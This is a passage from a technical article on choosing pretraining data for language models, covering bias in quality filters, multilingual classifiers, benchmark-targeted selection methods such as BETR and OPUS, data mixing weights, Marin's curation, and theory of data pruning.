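| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

These preferences reflect the subjects of the reference sets. Reddit users often link to pages about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles on music and science. A home inspector's page may be clear and accurate but resemble little in these collections. Among occupations the classifier already favored, pages with more occupation-specific vocabulary scored even higher, but such vocabulary did not help pages from the least favored occupations.

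Social status had a smaller effect, with pages by people in less prestigious occupations scoring slightly lower on average. Nearly every filter scored individuals' pages higher than organizations' pages, even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors. A country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its economic output.

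Location mattered most for language identification. The widely used tool CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring group about products and equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after controlling for topic. Some of these pages contained text in two languages, and in others the tools misclassified foreign names as foreign-language text.

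*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a similar test on American school newspapers. A rebuilt version of GPT-3's classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Neither study trained language models on the filtered text, so they show whose writing a filter removes but not how much worse a model becomes at serving those people. Neither tested the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

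### Do classifiers work in other languages?

Many languages have too few good reference documents to train a classifier. One solution is to use a multilingual embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors, even across languages. A classifier that uses these embeddings can learn from examples in one language and score pages in another.

Messmer and colleagues used such embeddings in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) to train classifiers for 20 languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues report in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) that models trained on 15% of the tokens in FineWeb2, selected by these classifiers, matched models trained on the full dataset.

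Turki and colleagues compared these single-language classifiers with one trained on many languages together. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens for each test. The filters kept 10% of the text in French, Spanish and Chinese, and 56% in Arabic. The table gives average accuracy, though the benchmarks differ between languages.

| Language | No classifier | Single-language classifier | Multilingual classifier |
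|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Arabic | Not reported | 37.1% | 37.6% |

Filtering helped in all three languages where it was compared with using unfiltered data. The evidence that training the classifier on several languages is better than training it on one is weaker, because using a different random sample of training data changed average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French, about as much as most of the differences between the two classifiers.

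When the team filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, the resulting model scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier and 40.6% for one trained on other Romance languages, such as Spanish and Italian. The team suggests that the Romance-language classifier may have learned grammatical patterns that do not quite fit French. But it also used a different reference set from the other two, which could explain the difference.

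It is unclear whether these classifiers recognize informative writing across languages or just formatting that is common in instructions and Wikipedia articles. Their reference sets also included questions from MMLU and from Include, a test of regional knowledge, so the classifiers could favor text that resembles those tests. The team used versions of both tests to evaluate the models. Without Include, the Nordic classifier's lead over the French one shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2. Compared with no filtering, both classifiers raised scores on most knowledge tests but lowered French HellaSwag scores.

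Changing the ordinary web text a classifier is trained on may also improve it. Turki and colleagues replaced the random web pages with pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages are fluent but not very informative, so the new classifier had to learn a finer distinction than good text from spam. For the French classifier, this raised average accuracy from 40.9% to 41.7%, though a gain of that size could be due to chance.

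A threshold that works in one language may be wrong for another. Keeping 15% of the French text instead of 10% raised the multilingual classifier's result from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Arabic, where there is less text, keeping 10% and repeating it ten times lowered the result from 37.6% to 37.0%. Applying the FineWeb-Edu threshold to other languages can leave very little text. *DAiSy* (2026) reports that a multilingual version of its classifier gave the required score of 3 to 1.56% of documents across French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. These documents contained 39 billion of 2.27 trillion tokens, or 1.7%, compared with about 9% for the original classifier on English text.

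## Can data be chosen for its effect on a target task?

Benchmarks influence quality filters indirectly. The DCLM team, for example, tried many reference sets and kept the one that led to the best scores. Other methods use developer-supplied examples of a target task, such as exam questions with answers, to search for pretraining text that will help a model do that task. The simplest of these methods look for text that resembles the examples. More direct ones estimate how much training on a document would lower the model's loss on the examples.

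### Text that resembles the target

DSIR, a method from 2023, compares word frequencies. It uses a hash function to sort every word and every pair of neighboring words (n-grams) into one of 10,000 buckets. It then measures the share $p_j$ of the target text's n-grams in bucket $j$, and the share $q_j$ of the raw pool's. If document $x$ has $c_j(x)$ n-grams in that bucket, its importance weight is

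$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{raw}}(x)} = \prod_j \left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)^{c_j(x)}.$$

Suppose the target is medical text, where "patients" is 40 times as common as in the pool and "buy" is a tenth as common. A document that uses "patients" twice and "buy" once, and whose other words are equally common in both, has a weight of 40 × 40 × 0.1 = 160. DSIR samples documents at random, with a higher chance of picking those with higher weights, so the selected text as a whole has roughly the target's mix of words.

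Matching word frequencies does not seem to help much. DSIR did worse than random selection in the leverage-score experiment described earlier. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared DSIR with random selection four times, using models with 0.77 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. DSIR's average benchmark score was higher in two of the comparisons and lower in the other two, never by more than 0.4 points.

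Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) compares meaning instead of words. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) took more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. They embedded these examples and 10 million web documents, then ranked the documents by similarity to each example. A document's score is its best rank for any example. A page on photosynthesis can therefore score highly by closely matching one biology question, even if it is unrelated to the other examples.

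Ranking the whole pool this way would take too much compute, so the team trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the 10 million documents, ran it on all 24 trillion tokens in the pool, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

Both the scoring rule and the intermediate ranking matter. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens, scoring documents by their similarity to the closest example gave an average of 62.2 on the ten benchmarks, while scoring them by average similarity to all the examples gave 58.2. Skipping the intermediate ranking and training fastText directly to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages gave 59.7. That classifier was 99.5% accurate, probably because the two kinds of text look so different that it could separate them without learning much about their content.

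BETR also did well in longer training, where models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 66.5 with BETR, 64.8 with DCLM's classifier and 63.3 with no quality filter. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained over 500 models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. By these estimates, BETR matches DCLM's classifier with about 55% of the compute on this pool and 40% on Nemotron-CC. The best share of text to keep grew with training compute.

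Choosing a single benchmark as the target produces a specialist. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens:

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

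Selecting only for HellaSwag gave a lower average than the 56.0 reached with no quality filter, and it left MMLU scores barely above random guessing. However, selecting for one test also helped on related ones. Text chosen for the easier ARC questions also raised scores on other science tests.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects documents that strongly activate many of the same neurons in a language model as the target examples. It runs an existing model, such as Qwen3-1.7B, on the target examples and records, for each one, the 0.3% of neurons in each layer that respond most strongly. A neuron that is in this group for 80% of the examples gets a weight of 0.8. A candidate document scores highly if its own most active neurons have high weights.

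The experiments used 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, a fifth of a RefinedWeb sample. When data was selected and a model trained separately for each of six benchmarks, the neuron method averaged 49.8% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for BETR, 47.4% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 44.9% for random selection. When one model was trained for all six benchmarks, the neuron method scored 48.5% and BETR scored 44.4%, slightly below random selection.

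That last result conflicts with BETR's success on ten targets at once. The difference may arise because the later experiment selected an equal share of text for each benchmark separately, then merged the results without removing documents selected more than once. It also used much smaller models.

The neuron method also takes far more compute than a fastText classifier. If it reads every document in full, scoring 150 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 times as much compute as training the 1.2-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. A fairer comparison would use the scoring compute to train the model on randomly selected data for longer.

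### Estimating a document's effect

Text can resemble a task without teaching a model anything new about it. Influence functions try to measure the effect directly, by estimating how the loss on the target would change if training gave slightly more weight to document $x$:

$$I(x) = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x).$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter. $\nabla L_{\text{target}}$ is the same list for the loss on the target examples. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the document's gradient into how far the trained parameters would move. For the same gradient, they move less in directions where the loss curves sharply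 than in directions where it is nearly flat. The minus sign reflects that training moves the parameters against the gradient. A negative $I(x)$ means the document lowers the target loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures 4 and 0.5, and the target gradient is (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (2, 1). Dividing by the curvatures gives (0.5, 2), so its influence is −2.5. Document B has the gradient (3, −1), which becomes (0.75, −2), so its influence is +1.25. Without $H^{-1}$, both documents would appear to help, but B does harm because it moves the low-curvature, easily moved parameter in the wrong direction.

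For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that changes to the training data are small. However, pretraining usually stops well before a minimum, and selection removes most of the text. Practical methods therefore replace parts of the formula with approximations. Gradient-based selection takes less computation on instruction datasets because they are small.

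Datamodels predict the target loss from the choice of training documents. In the simplest form, each document $x$ has a fixed effect $\tau_x$, and a model trained on the set $S$ has the loss

$$L_{\text{target}}(S) \approx b + \sum_{x \in S} \tau_x.$$

One could estimate each document's effect on the target task by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression. DsDm, a 2024 method, avoids most of this work by estimating the effects from the gradients of smaller models. It then keeps the documents predicted to lower the loss on that task most. DsDm reports that, for models of about 1.3 billion parameters, this roughly halved the compute needed to match other selection methods.

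The sum treats every document's effect as independent, but a second explanation of the same fact usually adds less than the first. A document's usefulness also changes as the model learns. MATES, another method from 2024, accounts for this change by periodically training the current model for one step on each document in a sample and measuring the change in loss on reference text. It then trains a small model to predict that change from a document's text, and uses the predictions to choose data for the next stretch of training. Its successor, Group-MATES, also accounts for overlap between documents.

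### Choosing text at every step

GREATS and OPUS select again at each training step. They take a batch of candidate passages, estimate how much each would lower the loss on target text, and train on only some of them. GREATS compares the gradients of the candidates with that of the target text. But modern optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, rescale the gradients first. OPUS therefore compares the target gradient with the update the optimizer would actually make. Its score for a passage $z$ is

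$$U(z) = \eta\, u_z \cdot g - \eta^2\, u_z \cdot G,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_z$ is the passage's gradient after rescaling, and $g$ is the gradient of the target loss. $G$ is the sum of the rescaled gradients of the passages already chosen for this step, so the second term penalizes repetition. Compared with an influence function, OPUS replaces the inverse Hessian with the optimizer's own rescaling, and predicts the effect of one step rather than of a whole training run.

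The target text is 30 million tokens of ordinary pretraining documents that resemble benchmark questions. Using the questions themselves would make the gradients noisier. OPUS samples passages with probabilities that rise with their scores, because always taking the top ones would give too much weight to errors in the estimates. To save compute, it compresses the gradients and scores each passage on its first 512 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 6,144-token passages, so each score depended on only a twelfth of the passage. Selection added 4.7% to the training compute.

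Wang and colleagues trained each model on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb, using two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks. The last row shows a longer run for comparison.

| Selection | 0.77B, AdamW | 0.77B, Muon | 1.5B, AdamW | 1.5B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.29 | 39.72 | 40.36 | 40.29 |
| DSIR | 39.60 | 39.54 | 39.97 | 40.68 |
| GREATS | 39.67 | 39.41 | 39.25 | 39.23 |
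| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 40.24 | 39.87 | 40.43 | 40.74 |
| OPUS | 41.43 | 40.25 | 41.01 | 41.75 |
| Random, 60B tokens | 39.60 | 40.13 | 41.29 | 41.29 |

Among the 30-billion-token runs, OPUS had the highest average in all four settings, beating random selection by 0.5 to 2.1 points. GREATS did worse than random selection in three of the four. The paper's opening figure shows an average gain of 2.2 points for OPUS on the larger model, but the results table supports only 1.46 with Muon and 0.65 with AdamW.

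About 1.15 points of the 1.46-point average gain come from one small test, WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on WSC rose from 36.5% to 48.1%, but each question has two options, so both models did worse than random guessing. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks was about 0.3 points.

The smaller model's half-point gain with Muon also disappeared when either of two settings changed. With fewer candidates per step, OPUS scored 39.75 or 39.76, practically the same as random selection. Doubling the size of the compressed gradients should have made the estimates more accurate, but the score fell to 39.34, below random selection. Differences of half a point in this table probably mean little.

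OPUS looks much better when the models are compared by loss. On FineWeb-Edu, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with OPUS reached the same held-out loss after 17 billion tokens that the model trained on random text reached after 60 billion. But OPUS chose from pages with an educational score of 3, while the random text came from pages with scores of 4 and 5. Pages with a score of 3 made up 60% of the full pool, so if the held-out text had the same makeup, the OPUS model was trained on text more like the test text.

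The method may be more useful for adapting a model to a specialist field. When Wang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on a science collection, the model did better on science tests after 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS than after 3 billion tokens without selection.

### Weights instead of a cutoff

Estimating effects is easier for large groups of documents than for single ones. A developer can divide the data by source, topic or quality and give group $i$ a weight $k_i$, the share of training tokens drawn from it. The weights add up to 1. If the group contains $T_i$ tokens and training runs for $D$ tokens, the model goes through the group

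$$E_i = \frac{k_i D}{T_i}$$

times. A strict quality filter is a special case in which most groups have a weight of zero.

Suppose a pool has 1 trillion tokens of good text, 3 trillion of average text and 6 trillion of poor text, and training runs for 5 trillion tokens. If a filter keeps only the good text, the model sees all of it five times. If training samples the three groups at 60%, 30% and 10%, the model sees the good text three times, half of the average text once, and a twelfth of the poor text once. The model still sees good text most often, but with less repetition and more variety.

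Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe both simple rules and learned weights. Sampling each group in proportion to its size is a common default that minimizes repetition. Multilingual models often use a temperature $T$ to give small languages more weight:

$$k_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the group's share of the data. At $T=1$ nothing changes. With two languages that make up 90% and 10% of the data, $T=3.33$, a value used in several models, raises the smaller language's weight to 34%. UniMax spreads the weight evenly but limits how often any group repeats.

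Learned weights usually come from small models, because training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute. *DoReMi* trains a small reference model on a default mixture, then trains a second small model with 280 million parameters, raising the weights of the groups where this second model performs worst relative to the reference. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on The Pile with the resulting weights improved average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over the default weights. DoReMi needs no target task, because it is designed to avoid poor performance on any group.

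*RegMix* (2025) uses regression to predict a model's loss from its data mixture. It works like the Olmo 3 method described earlier, but it predicts loss instead of test results and fits the regression to a few hundred models of only 1 million parameters. The developer can then compare any number of new mixtures without training on them. The predicted ranking had a 97% rank correlation with the results of 1-billion-parameter models, although small runs do not always predict larger ones this well.

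These methods depend on useful groups, which Common Crawl lacks. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that sort web pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or news article. They found that weighting these groups also improved selection by quality. *CLIMB*, from Nvidia, groups documents by their embeddings and searches for good weights over several rounds of small runs. Its 950-million-parameter model, trained on 400 billion tokens, averaged 2.0% higher than Llama 3.2 1B on 12 reasoning tests. The two models differ in more than their data, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the weights. Random sampling is a better baseline, and weights chosen for social science improved results in that field by 5% over it.

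### How Marin chose its mixture

Marin, a project begun at Stanford, trains language models in public. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team chose data for a large run. They started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Many of the datasets came from the same web crawls, so the team removed duplicates across the whole collection, which eliminated 2.33 billion documents with 2.13 trillion tokens. Removing documents that shared a 13-word passage with a benchmark eliminated another 14 billion tokens. About 23 trillion tokens remained, or 92% of the original.

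The team then used embeddings to sort the documents into 40 topics and a trained scorer to sort them into five quality bands, which gave 200 groups. They set the boundaries between bands separately for prose, code, mathematics and other kinds of content, since a single scale could rate good code as poor prose.

Next they trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, tested them on benchmarks, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 weights. They used the regression to guide the final mixture. About five runs per weight is enough to roughly estimate each group's own effect, but far too few to measure separately how each of the 19,900 pairs of groups interacts.

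The pipeline has no step that discards everything below a quality threshold. Held argues that some documents are worth repeating many times, while lower-quality ones are still useful because a model will encounter a lot of messy text. The regression can give a low-quality group a weight near zero, but it can also keep some of the group if its subject is rare. Olmo 3's developers took a similar approach.

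Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished training on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. Cleaning had left 23 trillion tokens, so the team had enough data to train without repeating text, and any repetition was a choice to favor particular groups.

### When curated sources help

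Developers often add Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to web text, assuming that these sources are better. The DCLM experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how good the web text already is. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens, drawn either entirely from the web or with a third from Wikipedia, books, arXiv, Stack Exchange and GitHub.

Replacing some of the web text with curated sources raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, which is lightly filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text came from DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline's pages were apparently more useful for these tests than the average page of the curated sources.

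Developers may still have reason to include code and scientific papers, because CORE measures general language tasks and would not fully reflect gains in programming. The proportions were also fixed in advance, following an earlier dataset, so a smaller share of some sources might have helped even with DCLM-Baseline.

### Saving the best text for last

The weights can also change during training. Developers often save their best text for the final phase, known as annealing or cooldown, when the learning rate falls toward zero. They do this partly because the model has less time to forget what it learns then, and partly because a small, good dataset can make up a large share of a short phase without much repetition. For example, 100 billion tokens could fill half of a final phase of 200 billion tokens in one pass, but would need 50 passes to fill half of a run of 10 trillion.

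The Marin project has used such phases in at least two models. Marin describes a second cooldown for the 8-billion-parameter model, between 11.1 and 12.75 trillion tokens, with several datasets that the team had created or others had released since the first cooldown. Short annealing experiments helped the team choose the mixture, but they decided on the phases as deadlines and available data changed. The plan for the 535-billion-parameter model reserved about 20% of the tokens for a later stage called mid-training, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Dial's chart of the training loss marks two changes to the data mixture.

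We can't tell from either run how much the timing itself helped, because the mixture, the learning rate and sometimes the length of the passages changed at similar points, and no matching model was trained on the same text in a different order. There is stronger evidence that short final phases let researchers compare datasets with little compute. For instance, the test of text extraction on code described earlier changed only the end of a model's training.

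Developers of multilingual models sometimes change the language weights gradually during training. Chen and colleagues list one example, mmBERT, whose sampling temperature rose from 1.43 to 2 and then to 3.33. In the two-language example above, this would raise the weight of the language with 10% of the data from 18% to 25% and then 34%, so most of the extra repetition would come late in training.

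### Does selection by benchmark only fit the benchmark?

Choosing training text that resembles a test could raise a model's score on that test without making the model more capable in general. The chosen text could also contain the test's answers. Mizrahi and colleagues found little sign of such leakage. They used the benchmarks' training questions as targets, not the test questions, and removed web documents that overlapped with the tests. Skipping the removal changed the average score by only 0.2 points, and using the test questions as targets changed it by 0.1.

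A second selection used 39 other benchmarks as targets to test for narrowness. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of RefinedWeb text processed by the DCLM team. Each filter kept 10% of the tokens.

| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

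The objection is largely right about the first BETR selection. Selecting data to target the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points compared with DCLM's classifier, but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points, even though the ten cover science, general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. A developer who looked only at the ten would have chosen the model that did worst on the rest.

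The second selection did better on tests it had not targeted. On the ten standard benchmarks, it outscored DCLM's classifier by 0.2 points on this pool and by 0.7 on Nemotron-CC. Its score of 46.4 on the other 39 benchmarks is not a held-out result, because the team used questions from them to select the text. In smaller experiments, scores did not improve as the number of target benchmarks grew from one to five, but they rose steadily from five to 39. A broad set of targets therefore seems to work about as well as a carefully tuned reference set, without the trial and error. But both groups of benchmarks consist mainly of short questions with short answers, so even the held-out scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles long conversations or writing.

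OPUS also did better than random selection on six benchmarks that had not guided its choices. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.1 on them with OPUS and 38.1 with random selection. But the gains may depend little on the benchmark-like target text. When Wang and colleagues replaced that text with an ordinary held-out sample, the average on the original ten benchmarks fell from 41.8 to 41.0. The whole drop came from WSC, and the ordinary sample did slightly better on the other nine.

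Different data can produce similar scores. The selection that targeted the 39 benchmarks and the one made by DCLM's classifier had only 32% of their documents in common, yet the models trained on them performed almost identically on both sets of tests. The two BETR selections overlapped more, at 47%, but produced models with clearly different strengths.

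## When can most of the data be removed without loss?

A pretraining run often needs only a small part of the available text, so a developer can discard most of the pool without having to repeat data. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs 140 billion tokens. The table shows how many tokens different filters would leave from a pool of 15 trillion, the size of FineWeb.

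| Share kept | Tokens left | Passes over the data in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15T | 0.009 |
| 10% | 1.5T | 0.09 |
| 1% | 150B | 0.93 |
| 0.5% | 75B | 1.9 |

Without a filter, the model would train on a random 140 billion tokens, about 1% of the pool. Keeping the top 10% leaves more than ten times as many tokens as the run needs, so the filter changes which text the model trains on but not how much. The run would repeat text only if the filter kept less than 0.93% of the pool. In a longer run, at 600 tokens per parameter, the same model would go through the top 10% almost three times.

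### Better scores or shorter training

The claim that a small part of the data is enough can mean that a model trained on selected text does at least as well as one trained on the same number of tokens from the whole pool. It can also mean that the model trained on selected text reaches a given score after fewer tokens, and only this saves training compute.

DCLM's threshold test supports the first claim. Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens each and changed only the share of documents that their classifier kept:

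| Documents kept | CORE | MMLU | Average of all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

Keeping 10% of the documents instead of 20% raised CORE by 2.3 points and MMLU by 5 points. The average across all 53 tasks was no better at 10% than at 15%, which suggests that the best threshold depends on which tests are used.

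A much stricter threshold would probably have meant training on some of the data more than once. The run needs 1.8% of the 7.85-trillion-token pool, and the published DCLM-Baseline, made with the 10% threshold, keeps only 1.6% of its own pool.

FineWeb-Edu supports the second claim. The 1.71-billion-parameter models that Penedo and colleagues trained on it reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, about an eighth of what models trained on Matrix needed. Matrix was processed with a different pipeline, so this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. FineWeb is a better baseline because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it. The FineWeb models scored 33% after 350 billion tokens, so the filter cut the tokens needed by a factor of about nine.

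The FineWeb-Edu models still led after 350 billion training tokens, scoring 37% on MMLU, so their advantage lasted beyond early training. But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the saving in training tokens was measured on a test of the kind of knowledge the filter favors.

Token savings can look dramatic because extra data brings slow progress. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, cite an earlier estimate for large language models whose main constraint is data. In it, loss follows a power law in the number of training tokens $D$:

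$$L \propto D^{-0.095}.$$

On this curve, lowering the loss by 5% takes 1.7 times as many tokens, and lowering it by 10% takes three times as many. A filter that lowers the loss by a few percent can therefore save a large share of the tokens.

### Why selected examples can beat random ones

Sorscher and colleagues studied whether careful selection could make error fall faster than the power law, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" is a fixed list of $N$ numbers, $T$, and each example $x$ is a list of $N$ random numbers. The label is $y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$, so the teacher divides the examples into two classes with a flat boundary. A "student" with $N$ parameters learns this boundary from $P$ labeled examples. The important quantity is the number of examples per parameter, $\alpha = P/N$.

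When the examples are random, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving the error takes twice as much data. To prune the data, a briefly trained student with parameters $J$ gives each example a margin,

$$m = y\,(J \cdot x).$$

Easy examples lie far from the boundary on the correct side, so they have large margins, while hard examples have small ones. The developer keeps the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins and trains a new student on them.

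A one-dimensional case shows why this can work. Suppose the labels change from negative to positive at an unknown point between 0 and 1. With 1,000 random examples, the gap between the two examples on either side of that point is typically about 0.002 wide. The other 998 examples do not narrow the gap further. A learner that could always pick an example in the middle of the remaining gap would halve it each time and reach the same width with nine examples.

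The full model behaves similarly. If $f$ stays fixed while the pool grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, then falls more slowly, following the usual power law. The exponential decline continues only if the developer prunes more strictly as the pool grows, because a larger pool contains more examples very close to the boundary.

With few examples per parameter, keeping the hard ones is worse than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easy ones. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and the detail in hard examples is useful only after the student has learned that rough position. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch between hard and easy examples when they trained an image classifier on parts of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

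Like the 140-billion-token example, this comparison fixes the number of training examples and varies the size of the pool they are selected from. But the mathematics concerns a linear classifier with correct labels, and the experiments use images. The results explain how strict selection could help a language model, but they cannot be used to determine the right threshold for web text.

### How accurate must the score be?

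The exponential improvement requires a nearly perfect measure of difficulty. If the scoring student's boundary is tilted away from the teacher's, the examples that look hardest are not always the most informative. For a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. For a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. These limits apply even to fairly accurate scorers, since in this model a tilt of 10 degrees means misclassifying only 5.6% of examples, and 20 degrees means 11%.

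In practice, the scores used to choose which examples to keep have worked poorly when much of the data is removed. Sorscher and colleagues tested existing scores on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and most did poorly. The best matched training on the full dataset only when about 80% of the images were kept. All the scores also made the classes more unequal in size, so the team had to partly rebalance the classes to avoid lower accuracy.

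*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more broadly that pruning by scores generally does not work when it keeps 30% of the data or less. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, similarly found that random pruning did better than two well-known scores on three classification datasets when the most data was removed. They suggest that an easy example can be redundant in a large dataset but necessary in a small one, and that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

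These results seem to conflict with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only about 9% of FineWeb. They probably differ because that 9% is still 1.3 trillion tokens, with many examples of most common subjects. FineWeb-Edu also selects documents by educational value rather than by how difficult they are for a model.

### When the hardest examples are wrong

An example can be hard because it is informative or because its label is wrong. Freese and Theunissen tested this by replacing some training labels with random ones. Both scores ranked the mislabeled examples among the most valuable, so pruning removed correctly labeled examples first and accuracy fell sharply. Removing the highest-scoring examples first initially raised accuracy.

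In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extended the linear theory to imperfect labels. They compared keeping hard examples with random pruning in four situations, combining much or little data with good or poor labels. A small subset of hard examples gave the lowest error only when data was plentiful and labels were good. In the other three situations, keeping all the data was best.

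They also proved that, with plentiful data and an excellent scorer, the best subset of a fixed size consists of the hardest examples when labels are excellent and the easiest ones when labels are poor. If the labeler's decision boundary is slightly tilted from the true one, all the mislabeled examples lie between the two boundaries. Many of these examples look hard, so keeping hard examples raises the share of wrong labels.

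In an ImageNet test, Dohmatob and colleagues used an image classifier to label and select the training images. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had been trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, accuracy was close to that of a model trained on the true labels.

Such theories usually assume that the scorer is given or comes from separate data. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, analyzed the more realistic case in which a developer trains the scorer on the dataset it will prune. In one example, the data formed two overlapping clusters, and 20% of the labels were flipped. After training a classifier on all the data, they dropped the examples it got wrong and trained a second, more accurate classifier on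 the rest.

This kind of cleaning also removes many correctly labeled examples. The clusters overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would disagree with about a third of the labels, and only about half of those would be flipped. The other half would be correct labels on examples that lie nearer the wrong cluster. Dropping these examples can still help, because they pull the classifier in the same wrong direction as the flipped labels.

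Cui and Lu warn that they kept regularization fixed. Regularization is a penalty on large parameters that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Pruning may have a similar effect, so with a better penalty the full dataset might have performed as well as the pruned one. They also found that keeping easy examples can hurt performance when data is scarce. If the first classifier is weak, the examples that are easy for it reinforce its mistakes, and keeping hard ones works better.

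### Testing the idea on web text

When a language model trains on text, the next token serves as the label. A page can have high perplexity because it contains unusual information or because it is garbled, and low-perplexity pages can be redundant. This may explain why Marion and colleagues got their best results by keeping text from the middle of the perplexity range. Training on half or even 30% of the text, chosen this way, worked slightly better than training on all of it.

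Their other results fit the theory's emphasis on accurate scores. With reference models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, keeping the middle 30% or 50% of the data was better than keeping the middle 70%. With smaller reference models, keeping less data usually made results worse. The best model trained on data pruned with the 52-billion-parameter reference had 2.2% lower perplexity than the best one trained on data pruned with a 124-million-parameter reference. A small reference model trained on Wikipedia also worked 0.69% better than one trained on Common Crawl.

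Training on the text with the lowest perplexity gave the worst results, and the results got worse as the reference model grew, presumably because a larger model is better at identifying text that adds nothing new.

But the evidence that pruning improved the trained models is not strong. In the test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, even random pruning sometimes gave lower perplexity than no pruning. Removing text at random cannot improve its average quality, so part of the reported 1.5% gain from perplexity pruning could be noise. Training was also short, at only about five tokens per parameter by the paper's count.

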